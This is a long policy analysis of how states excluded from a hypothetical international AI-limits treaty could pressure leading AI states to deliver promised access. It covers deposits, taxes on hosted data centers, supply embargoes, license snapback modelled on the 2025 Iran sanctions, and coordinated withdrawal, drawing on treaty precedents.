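Between May and October 2025, the United States had the stronger position. The UAE had announced a huge campus that would be of little use without American chips, and the United States could withhold the export licenses. Nvidia lost sales during the wait, but the delay did the US government little harm. The supplier used delay to get firmer commitments from the recipient, which is the opposite of what security for promised access is meant to achieve.

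The investments themselves give the United States more security. An Emirati stake in an American power plant is subject to American law, and the US government could freeze it in a dispute. If the chips stopped coming, the UAE could hold back the rest of its $1.4 trillion but could not easily recover what it had already spent. A recipient in this position should invest in installments, each due only after the matching chips have arrived.

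The UAE gained some security of its own when American companies began installing chips there, but only from equipment those companies owned. If Microsoft owns a data center in Abu Dhabi, seizing it would hurt an American company. If G42 buys the chips, Nvidia has already been paid, and G42 has equipment that needs American parts and software. The American side can then use that equipment as a hostage, even though it is in the UAE.

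Since July 2026, the United States has no longer been able to slow deliveries by delaying individual license applications from approved recipients. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that this left no room for debate within the administration. But the department issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, and could presumably change it the same way. The April 2027 deadline also gives the United States new leverage. If G42 becomes a US company to keep its access, it will come under American jurisdiction.

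The UAE eventually got broad access, but it is hard to tell which of its contributions mattered most. It offered money, cheap energy and help in a war, and few excluded states could match even one of these in scale. Approved companies will also have to make fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investments, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. This makes it easier for them to invest even more in the United States.

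### What a host could do to a data center

The mildest measure is a special tax for as long as access is late. Suppose a leading state's company owns a data center in an excluded state that earns $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. The host can take up to $2 billion a year, or $0.5 billion a quarter, before the owner would do better to close the center. In the running example, the leading state gains $1 billion from each quarter of delay, so the host would need to tax more than two such centers in every late quarter to make delay unprofitable.

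That assumes the government gives its companies' losses the same weight as its own. If it counts each dollar they lose as 30 cents, the host needs seven data centers. A leading state that insured its companies against foreign taxes and seizures would have to cover their losses, which would make the hostage more effective.

The host could also cut the data center's power. Like a tax, a power cut costs the owner more the longer it lasts, and the host can reverse it on the day access begins. But local hospitals and businesses may rely on the same servers, and foreign customers who leave may not return.

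A host that seized the center would get assets worth much less than the center's purchase price. The chips need spare parts, software updates and engineers, and the owner may be able to erase its models remotely or cut the center off from them. The host would keep a building, a cooling system, a power connection and chips it might struggle to repair. By Williamson's "ugly princess" argument, this is an advantage, because the host has little reason to contrive a breach as an excuse for seizure. But seizure would not compensate the excluded states for late access.

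The hostage also loses value with age. A data center might cost $10 billion, with $6 billion for chips that lose their value evenly over five years and $4 billion for buildings and power equipment that lose theirs evenly over twenty. After three years it would be worth $5.8 billion. If construction finished when the excluded states accepted their limits, and access was due three years later, more than 40 percent of the security would be gone before the leading state could be late. The company might keep installing new chips, but it could stop whenever its government planned a delay. A hosting agreement could therefore set a minimum value for the equipment, like the minimum balance in the escrow account, and require cash to cover any shortfall.

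Investment treaties may hinder all these measures. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, analyze how such treaties stop a host from changing the terms of a deal after a company has invested. In their model, once a few poor countries sign, the rest follow, and all end up worse off. An excluded state with such a treaty might owe compensation for a tax it imposed because access was late. The AI agreement should list the measures a host may take, bar treaty claims over those measures, and require the host to wait for the registrar's certificate of delay before taking them.

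### The risk of attack

A foreign data center can also be lost through events unrelated to the agreement. US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and in March drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The UAE kept its plans. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* that in October the country's ambassador in Washington still spoke of continued investment.

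If war destroyed a data center that served as a hostage, the leading state would lose the center even if it had not delivered access late, and would then have less reason to deliver on time. If the chance of destruction is 5 percent each year, the chance over five years is about 23 percent. The leading state could promise to rebuild the center or deposit cash instead, but it might be fighting in the same war and be slow to do either.

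A data center held as security may itself attract an attack. An enemy of the United States that cannot reach Virginia may be able to reach Abu Dhabi, so the host takes on some of the risk from the owner's enemies. Spreading the equipment over several countries reduces the damage from any one attack. But Eden and colleagues list this among the ways that companies avoid being held hostage, because each host then has less equipment to threaten.

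### States that supply what AI companies need

A state can also have leverage over a leading state without hosting its property, if it sells something the leading state's companies need. The clearest recent case is rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licenses for seven of these metals, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. In October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material.

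Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of that month. China then suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, but kept the April licensing system. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended one of its own export restrictions. China got these concessions from the other leading state within weeks, and because its suspension was temporary, it could still threaten to restore the rules in later talks.

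But China used this leverage for itself. It would probably owe access too under an AI agreement, so excluded states could not rely on it to punish late delivery. Some other suppliers are based in places without leading AI companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them.

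Minerals and energy usually give less leverage over AI in particular. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but batteries use the majority of it, so an embargo would hurt car makers more than AI companies. Oil and gas exporters also have less leverage, because buyers can usually find another seller. Cheap electricity for a data center is harder to replace, but an exporter can use it as leverage only by hosting the center.

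Several important suppliers are already working with the United States through an initiative called Pax Silica. On November 15, 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The declaration set up five working groups and created no binding duties. The members want more suppliers and less dependence on any one supplier, so success would weaken the leverage that some members now have. A country such as South Korea may also think it is more likely to get early access by staying close to Washington than by threatening an embargo on behalf of poorer states.

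Most excluded states have no such input and too little spare electricity to attract a large data center. They would need a supplier to impose an embargo on their behalf, and the supplier would want something in return because it would lose sales.

### Stockpiles and what they do to the threat

An embargo harms the buyer only after its stocks run out. Suppose suppliers stop selling to the leading state on the first day it is late, and it loses $1.5 billion a quarter once its stocks are gone. If its stocks last six months, it still gains from any delay shorter than six quarters. The embargo alone therefore deters only long delays, unlike the $6 billion deposit described earlier, which deters only short ones.

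The next table combines them, in billions of dollars. As before, the judging body catches half of delays, so the average loss from the deposit cannot exceed $3 billion. The suppliers are assumed to act on every real delay.

| Quarters late | Gain from delay | Average loss from deposit | Result with six months of stocks | Result with a year of stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Loses 0.2 | Loses 0.2 |
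| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Loses 0.4 | Loses 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Loses 1.5 | Breaks even |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Loses 2.0 | Gains 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Loses 2.5 | Gains 0.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Loses 3.0 | Breaks even |
| 8 | 8.0 | 3.0 | Loses 4.0 | Loses 1.0 |

The two threats together deter a delay of any length if the leading state has six months of stocks, but with a year of stocks it can gain by delivering four or five quarters late. It has years to build up those stocks before its promise falls due. Excluded states could ask for a limit on stockpiles, but a store of rare earths is much easier to hide than a data center. They could also ask for a larger deposit to cover the quarters before the shortage begins.

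### Relocation and force

Companies can move as well as stockpile. When Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry through its National Energy Program, foreign companies moved their drilling rigs abroad, canceled new investments and enlisted the US government's help. Eden and colleagues report that the companies defeated the program. AI companies could respond even sooner by declining to build in any country that had reserved a right to tax or seize their equipment. That country would then lose jobs and computing power as well as its security. The agreement itself would have to commit the leading state to a minimum investment, and that state would perhaps have to pay its companies to make it.

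A supplier that threatens an embargo also encourages its customers to find alternatives. During the Cold War, the United States gradually loosened its embargoes on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc, partly because Western European countries were willing to sell similar goods. A rival would need many years to replace ASML's machines, while a new mine and refinery may be enough to replace a mineral supplier. In both cases, each threat makes investing in a replacement look more worthwhile.

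The worst outcome of seizing a data center is a military response. Egypt nationalized the British- and French-owned Suez Canal Company in July 1956, and within four months Britain, France and Israel had invaded. They withdrew under heavy American pressure, but a small state might not be able to count on that pressure if the seized property were American. A leading state might also strike a seized data center to keep its chips or models from a rival, and could call the strike a security measure.

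The danger is probably greatest when the host can seize everything at once, because the owner then has a reason to act first. The owner has much less reason to do so if the host can only impose a tax that starts after a certificate of delay, has a fixed ceiling and ends when access begins. Excluded states that host data centers would therefore do better to give up the right to seize them in exchange for clear permission to tax them.

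## Making restrictions return to the leading states when they are late

Most excluded states have no foreign data centers to tax and no vital supplies to withhold. But an agreement that limits AI will probably let the leading states do some things that it forbids others to do, and it could end those permissions when promised access is late. The closest precedent is snapback, the automatic return of suspended restrictions when someone finds or declares a party in breach. Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. The idea of applying it to late access to AI is an inference.

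### How a veto came to restore sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran cheated, the UN Security Council might have to restore its sanctions. That would normally take nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members could veto it. Russia or China seemed likely to do so.

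The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) solved this by changing the question that the Council would vote on:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. This starts a 30-day clock. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution before the 30 days are over.
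4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

A veto in the third step blocks the sanctions relief, so the sanctions return. The United States, Britain or France could each restore them alone. The state that complained could also stop the countdown by reporting that the problem was solved.

The nuclear deal had a separate dispute procedure, which took up to 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. A joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, and foreign ministers then had another 15. A three-member board could give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five more days to consider. A state that was still dissatisfied could stop keeping its own promises, notify the Security Council or do both.

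### The 2025 snapback and the year after it

The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Most Council members disagreed, and the UN secretary-general took no action because of the uncertainty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025).

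Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025. Rudaw reported that they complained Iran had no civilian justification for its stock of highly enriched uranium, and offered to keep negotiating during the 30 days that followed. *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (Amiri, 2025) says South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the resolution to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions on September 19, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. Voting on whether to continue relief, rather than whether to restore sanctions, still mattered because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them.

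Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, but the proposal lost by the same margin on September 26. The sanctions returned the next day. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia's ambassador had told the Council that there "will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void".

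The main legal objection was that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. The three countries had opened that procedure in January 2020, but it never produced a result. Russia and China also blamed the United States for breaking the deal first.

A year later, the sanctions exist but the UN has little ability to monitor them. Snapback also revived a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council never reached the consensus needed to approve its members (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, despite 11 votes in favor. Russia argued that the meeting had no legal basis because Resolution 2231 had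 expired in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The dispute had also kept the Council from choosing the heads of its committees for 2026 (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

Britain says the UN sanctions on Iran bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany could help set up a monitoring team outside the Security Council, as happened for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

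The drafters had reversed the veto only for the return of the sanctions. Everything afterwards, including the panel's members and mandate, needed an ordinary decision that Russia and China could block. An AI agreement should therefore keep its registrar in office, without annual renewal, until a majority votes to replace it.

### Reversing snapback

Snapback punished Iran, which was in the excluded states' position because it had accepted limits and received relief. To protect excluded states, the agreement would have to take something from a leading state instead. Suppose State A holds a license to train models above the limit that binds everyone else. If State A misses the running example's access date of January 1, 2030, the license ends unless the excluded states vote to continue it.

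| Step | Iran, 2025 | State A, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | August 28: three governments declare that they believe Iran is in breach | February 15: the registrar's count of 31 late days in January becomes final |
| Vote | September 19: a resolution to continue relief fails | By March 17: the license continues only if two-thirds of the excluded states agree |
| Default | End of September 27: sanctions return | End of March 17: the license lapses |

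A registrar's count leaves less to argue about than a government's belief, and it avoids a repeat of the 2020 dispute over who may complain. Because the license needs two-thirds of the votes to continue, one hostile state cannot end it alone. If there are 100 excluded states, 34 of them can end it by refusing to vote for it.

If State A started the service on March 1, it would have 17 days to show that the service worked and keep its license. If it was still late at the end of March 17, it would be 76 days late and would have forfeited just under $2 billion of its deposit. State A would therefore face the suspension as well as the daily charge well before the deposit ran out.

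The agreement also has to specify which activities must stop when the restrictions return. Resolution 2231 did not apply the returning sanctions retroactively to existing contracts that were consistent with the deal. Under a similar rule, customers could keep using State A's existing models. Training runs already under way should pause, because otherwise State A could start a very large one on March 16. The right to suspend should last as long as the access is owed. The European countries triggered snapback only 51 days before their right to do so expired.

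### What a regime run by the leaders would control

Which privileges can be suspended depends on how the agreement distributes power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty introduced earlier, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It bans the largest training runs for everyone, including the United States and China, but gives those two countries most of the control.

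They would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy and the budget, appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and approves inspections of suspected violations. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, so they could also withhold the technical body's funding.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips between countries, and states outside the agreement would get none.

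The drafters argue that a small Council led by the United States and China reflects who already holds power in AI and can act quickly. They expect the Council to grow and leave its membership to negotiation. But an excluded state would have no vote unless both countries let it in, and either country could veto a motion to punish itself.

The draft already contains a mechanism much like snapback, though it favors the leading states. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless every Council member accepts it. The same wording could protect excluded states if it applied to the leading states' permissions.

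### Which privilege to suspend

In MIRI's draft, the technical body can authorize exceptions to the training ban for purposes such as medical technology, and a leading state's license to train above the limit could be one such exception. Excluded states could ask for their own inspector at each site, whose signature the leading state would also need. If access was late, that inspector would refuse to sign.

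An inspector can report a training run but cannot stop it. The most capable enforcer would be the other leading state, which has its own intelligence services and would gain from a pause in its rival's training. If only the United States were late, China would have good reason to enforce the suspension. But if both were late, they might agree to overlook each other's violations.

Hardware might eventually make suspensions easier to enforce. MIRI's drafters want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that show what the chips are doing. If chips also needed a new code every month to run large jobs, the registrar could enforce a suspension by withholding the code. Such mechanisms are at an early stage, and a state that makes its own chips could leave them out.

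Extra votes are the easiest privilege to remove, because the agreement's secretariat can stop counting them. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. But when the Soviet Union fell that far behind in 1964, the Assembly avoided formal votes for nearly a whole session rather than test the rule, and the United States stopped insisting that it be applied the next year.

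A leading state that lost its veto under MIRI's arrangement could no longer block inspections or the choice of a registrar, which might matter a lot to it. However, if the other members could rewrite the training limits while its veto was suspended, it might leave the agreement. The suspension should therefore cover only decisions about access and inspections.

The agreement could let leading states restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines to other members only while the leading states deliver AI access on time. If a leading state was late, companies in other countries could sell to those members without its permission.

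Those countries would have to enforce this suspension, which would be hard. The United States claims control over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, so a Dutch or Taiwanese supplier that sold without American approval would risk losing American parts and customers. But if suppliers did sell, the excluded states would get something useful, which a pause in training would not directly give them.

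### Rights that lapsed in the past

The Treaty of Versailles tied the withdrawal of Allied troops to Germany's compliance. The troops were to occupy the land west of the Rhine for 15 years from January 1920. If Germany faithfully carried out the treaty, they would leave one zone after five years, another after ten and the last after 15. Article 430 allowed them to return at once if a commission found that Germany was refusing to pay reparations.

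When the first withdrawal came due in January 1925, the Allies stayed another year because Germany had not disarmed as promised. They withdrew from the last zone in 1930, five years early. In March 1936 Germany sent its army into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarized. France and Britain protested but did not send their troops back.

Under the Treaty of Versailles, delaying a withdrawal was much easier than starting a new occupation. An AI agreement should therefore give the leading states short licenses that expire unless renewed. If a leading state had a permanent right, the excluded states would have to take it away, probably when that state was strongest. But victors imposed the Versailles terms on a defeated country, so the treaty is no evidence that a leading state would accept something similar.

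Patent law has a gentler sequence. Under Article 5A of the Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, a country can grant others a compulsory license to use a patented invention that the owner has not put to use there. Applicants for a license must wait until three years after the patent was granted or four years after it was filed, whichever is later, and the owner can defend its inaction with legitimate reasons. The country can revoke the patent only if compulsory licenses prove insufficient, and no earlier than two years after granting the first one.

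In 2012 India granted the company Natco a compulsory license to make a cancer drug patented by the German company Bayer, partly because Bayer was not making the drug in India. Natco paid a royalty and sold the drug for about 3 percent of Bayer's price. India could do this without Germany's consent because an Indian patent exists only under Indian law. But a patent also publishes the invention, while AI companies keep their best models secret, so an excluded state that canceled an AI company's patents would still not have the model.

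Radio licenses are closer to a license to train, because they often require the holder to build a network by a certain date. Under US rules, a license can end without any further decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) if the holder misses this deadline. For some mobile frequencies sold in 2008, a company that missed the first coverage target had its license shortened by two years, and a company that missed the last one lost its license only for the areas it did not serve.

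In practice, the FCC often gives companies more time. It granted several extensions to the satellite TV company Dish, later part of EchoStar. In 2025 the FCC's chairman questioned whether EchoStar was using its frequencies properly, and within months EchoStar agreed to sell licenses worth about $40 billion to AT&T and SpaceX. The threat of losing licenses seems to have worked, although the licenses never lapsed. But the FCC had an advantage that excluded states lack, because a company cannot openly run a national network if its own government forbids it.

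### If the leading state ignores the suspension

Suspending a leading state's training license can cost that state no more than defying the suspension would. Suppose the license is worth $3 billion a quarter to State A, but other countries' reactions would cost it $0.8 billion a quarter if it trained without one. State A would therefore keep training and lose only $0.8 billion a quarter, less than the $1 billion it gains from each quarter of delay. Making the license more valuable would not increase that loss.

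The agreement has to make defiance itself expensive. If unlicensed training doubled the daily charge on State A's deposit, defiance would cost another $2.4 billion a quarter, or $3.2 billion in all. Until the deposit ran out, State A would then do better to stop training. This works only if inspectors can still see what State A is doing, so the agreement should treat a refusal to admit them as unlicensed training.

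### Why a harsh suspension may go unused

Iran began to exceed its nuclear limits in July 2019, but the European countries waited six years to restore the sanctions. They were cautious partly because snapback would restore all the old sanctions at once, and Iran had warned that it would then stop keeping its own promises. Small states may be even more cautious. In 2007, arbitrators at the World Trade Organization found that Antigua could withhold up to $21 million a year in intellectual property rights from the United States in a dispute over online gambling. Antigua got formal permission in 2013 but has never used it.

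If there were only a 20 percent chance that the excluded states would end the whole $3 billion license, the expected cost to State A would be $0.6 billion a quarter, too little to deter delay. If they could instead suspend half of it, at a cost of $1.5 billion, and there were an 80 percent chance that they would, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion, so the smaller penalty would deter State A better. Following the radio rules, the license could shrink by 25 percent for each further month of delay.

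The automatic lapse also helps, because no state has to risk accusing a superpower. But State A would lobby for the two-thirds vote that would save its license, and it could offer favors to states that supported it. A secret ballot would make those deals harder, since State A could not check how anyone had voted.

### Suspending a privilege or releasing the excluded states

When one party breaks an agreement, the other's usual remedy is to stop complying. This was Iran's main remedy under the nuclear deal, because it had no way to make the Security Council restore lost benefits. After the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the deal's nuclear limits. By the time of the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. American sanctions were still in place, and everyone was in more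 danger than before.

Releasing excluded states from their AI limits could have the same result. More states would train powerful models, probably in a hurry, and once access began, nobody could take back what they had learned. Suspending State A's training license would instead reduce risky training, and the registrar could restore the license within a day. An exemption for safety testing would keep the suspension from slowing work that makes models less dangerous.

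Suspension can still increase risk indirectly. A leading state might reserve the right to leave the agreement if it lost a privilege, as Iran did. Ending export restrictions is also more dangerous than ending a training license, because it would spread chips that others could use to train models. Excluded states could reduce that danger by placing the chips in inspected data centers and using them only to run existing models.

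Release's main advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the leading state. An excluded state can just start training, though after years of restraint its threat to do so may not worry a leading state much. Release could also be partial, for example by raising the excluded states' training limit slightly for each quarter of delay, with inspectors still present.

Suspending the license first would be safer. The excluded states would then be released from their limits only if State A kept training without the license or was still late after a second quarter. By then, one state's release might matter little to State A, and the excluded states would probably have to stop observing the limits together to have much effect.

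## Threatening to leave the agreement together

An excluded state with no deposit to claim and no data center to tax can still stop honoring its own commitments. One small state doing this will hardly affect a leading state, but fifty doing it together might. The threat works only if their exit would hurt the leading states more than delay benefits them. The states threatening to leave must also be better off outside the agreement than waiting inside it, or nobody will believe them. And they have to stay united if a leading state offers some of them a separate deal.

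None of the AI proposals discussed so far describes such a threat in detail. The example below is inferred from theory, and the evidence comes from treaties on other subjects.

### Ten states and a threshold of six

Suppose ten excluded states each lose $150 million for every quarter that access is late, for a total of $1.5 billion, as in the running example. State A again gains $1 billion from the delay. It can ignore the departure of up to five states, but if six leave, the limits no longer protect its lead. The table shows the results for one quarter in millions of dollars, compared with staying in the agreement and waiting for each excluded state, and with delivering on time for State A.

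| Outcome | Each state that leaves | Each state that stays | State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on time | n/a | +150 | 0 |
| Late, and one to five leave | −100 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Late, and six or more leave | +50 | 0 | −3,000 |

Six of the ten states are willing to leave, while the other four depend too much on State A for trade or defense. Fear that one of the others will stay may be enough to stop the six. A state that leaves gains 50 if the other five also leave and loses 100 if any of them stays, so it must be more than two-thirds sure that all five will leave. If each has a 90 percent chance of leaving and decides independently, the chance that all five leave is only 59 percent. With a seventh willing state, the chance that at least five of the other six leave is 89 percent, which is high enough for leaving to make sense.

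If State A expects the six states to carry out their threat together, it does better to deliver on time. But it can instead pay the fifth and sixth states to stay. Paying each of them $160 million a quarter, slightly more than timely access is worth to them, costs $320 million and still leaves State A with a gain of $680 million from the delay. The other four would then lose by leaving, so they stay and get nothing. Paying one state would be enough, but the second payment protects State A if another state joins the leavers at the last minute. The second state may also accept much less, because once the first has accepted, the others no longer gain by leaving.

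State A could even use the promised access as a bribe, by giving it to two states on time and making the other eight wait. That would look like a partial delivery.

A larger group costs more to buy off. If all ten states were willing to leave, State A would have to pay five of them $800 million in total, which would leave it only $200 million from the delay. The agreement could also require State A to give every excluded state whatever it gives any one of them for staying. Paying all ten would cost $1.6 billion, more than State A gains from the delay, so it would do better to deliver. But State A could hide a payment in a loan or an arms sale, and the other states might never find out.

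A state's fear of being the only one to leave is easier to deal with. Each state could file a notice of withdrawal that takes effect only once six states have filed one, much like the climate deposit that counts only if everyone pays.

### The treaty that could have expired in 1995

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 resembles the bargain proposed for AI. It recognizes five states as nuclear powers. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Countries such as Italy and Switzerland did not want to commit themselves permanently on the basis of that promise. The treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

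In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons had a better bargaining tool than threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they could refuse to extend it permanently. Indonesia suggested renewing the treaty every 25 years, and Venezuela wanted to extend it by only five. But the opposition had begun to split before the conference opened. The Arab League took no joint position, so its members could decide separately, and Egypt seemed to have dropped an implied threat to leave the treaty, according to the Washington Institute. The United States lobbied governments one at a time. It also argued that the treaty would continue if the conference decided nothing, so a state could gain little by holding out.

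The members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the extension as part of a package that also included stronger review conferences, a list of disarmament aims and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. They write that the members had to address the Middle East to extend the treaty without a vote. Arab states say they agreed because of the resolution, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

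The Arab states gave up their bargaining power immediately in return for a promise with no date. The resolution's first paragraph endorses the aims of the Middle East peace process and recognizes that such efforts contribute to a weapons-free zone (United Nations, 1995). Israel, whose nuclear program worried the Arab states most, had never joined the treaty.

In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it did not take place. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in April 2013, and its ambassador said it could not go on agreeing to "outcomes that do not get implemented" (Fihn, *Discussions about consultations for convening a conference*, 2013). Arab states had threatened a boycott beforehand, but most of them stayed at the meeting. *Soldiering On* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013) reports that the next day the chairman postponed the discussion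 of the Middle East for a few hours in case Egypt came back, and then the meeting went on as usual.

The last three NPT review conferences ended without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Despite their disputes, the five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the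 draft. The United States and China might cooperate in the same way if both were late in providing promised access to AI.

A failed conference does the nuclear powers little harm, because the treaty stays in force. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it faced severe sanctions. Most members are also safer inside the treaty, since it keeps their neighbors from building bombs. They might have accepted a permanent treaty in 1995 even without American pressure, so the case does not prove that the holdouts could have won more.

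Excluded states should probably keep an expiry date on their limits. The limits could lapse every two years unless two-thirds of the excluded states vote to renew them. The agreement would have to state explicitly that the limits end if no vote is held. Otherwise, a leading state could argue, as the United States did in 1995, that they continue.

### Unity and its price at Cancún

Developing countries held together at the World Trade Organization's conference in Cancún in September 2003. Many observers had expected them to split, and *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) explains why. Once one member of a weak coalition takes a private offer, the others fear being left alone and take offers too. In the 1980s, ten developing countries tried to keep services out of trade talks, but other developing countries joined richer countries in writing the text that launched the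 negotiations.

The coalition at Cancún, the G22, wanted deeper cuts in farm subsidies than the United States and the European Union had proposed. India wanted to protect its farmers from imports, while Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more, but the members had agreed on a compromise before the conference. The smaller members could also see that Brazil, China and India were not wavering. The United States reportedly offered some Central American members better access to its market and threatened to slow regional trade integration, but the group stayed together.

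The talks collapsed over other subjects, including rules on foreign investment. The EU was willing to drop all of these except simpler customs procedures. Botswana, speaking for the African Union, rejected even that, while South Korea insisted on negotiating all of them. The chairman then ended the conference. The developing countries had stopped a deal they disliked but had not won any cut in subsidies.

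The separate deals came afterwards. According to *The WTO Cancún Ministerial* (Fergusson, 2003), the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, said he would negotiate with "can-do" countries rather than "won't-do" ones. Some members of Congress wanted to refuse trade deals to countries in the group. Within two months, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Peru, Colombia and Thailand, which were all negotiating such deals, had distanced themselves from the group. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2003) reported that other countries had approached Zoellick about deals while the conference was collapsing.

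Blocking a new agreement is also easier than leaving an old one. The WTO works by consensus, so the countries at Cancún could keep the existing rules in place just by saying no. Excluded states have the same advantage before they sign an AI agreement, but once they have accepted limits, saying no has no effect unless they also stop observing those limits.

### The African Union and the International Criminal Court

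In January 2017 the African Union adopted a "withdrawal strategy" for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Many African governments felt the court unfairly targeted them. If every African member had left, the court would have lost 34 of its 124 members, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU's (other) ICC strategy*. The Independent reported that a large withdrawal would cripple the court.

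However, the decision only called on states to consider the strategy's recommendations, and it met vocal opposition, according to Human Rights Watch's *AU's 'ICC Withdrawal Strategy' Less than Meets the Eye* (2017). Three countries had announced in 2016 that they would leave the court. Gambia decided to stay after a new government took office, and South Africa did so after its High Court found the withdrawal unconstitutional. Journalists for Justice reported that only Burundi was still leaving. The human rights federation FIDH listed 14 African states that had reaffirmed their support for the court.

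The threat had some effect, as the three announcements dominated the court's annual meeting in 2016 and African states used it to demand concessions. But the governments that wanted to leave had misjudged how many others felt the same way. A threat over AI would also have to survive changes of government, which can make a country more or less willing to leave. After coups brought soldiers to power in Mali and Burkina Faso, both on FIDH's list, the two countries announced in 2025 that they were leaving the court.

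### Where the leavers could go

States that left an AI agreement in 2026 would have had an alternative. On June 17, while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners", the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new organization for cooperation on AI (Stan, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, 2026). A month later, 29 countries founded it in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

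Its practical value is still small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. The organization's reported aims are general and include no promise to provide models or computing power by a set date.

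China's open-weight models are more useful to a state that leaves the agreement. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so the supplier cannot switch them off later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the scores of open and closed models on one index. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the best publicly sold closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

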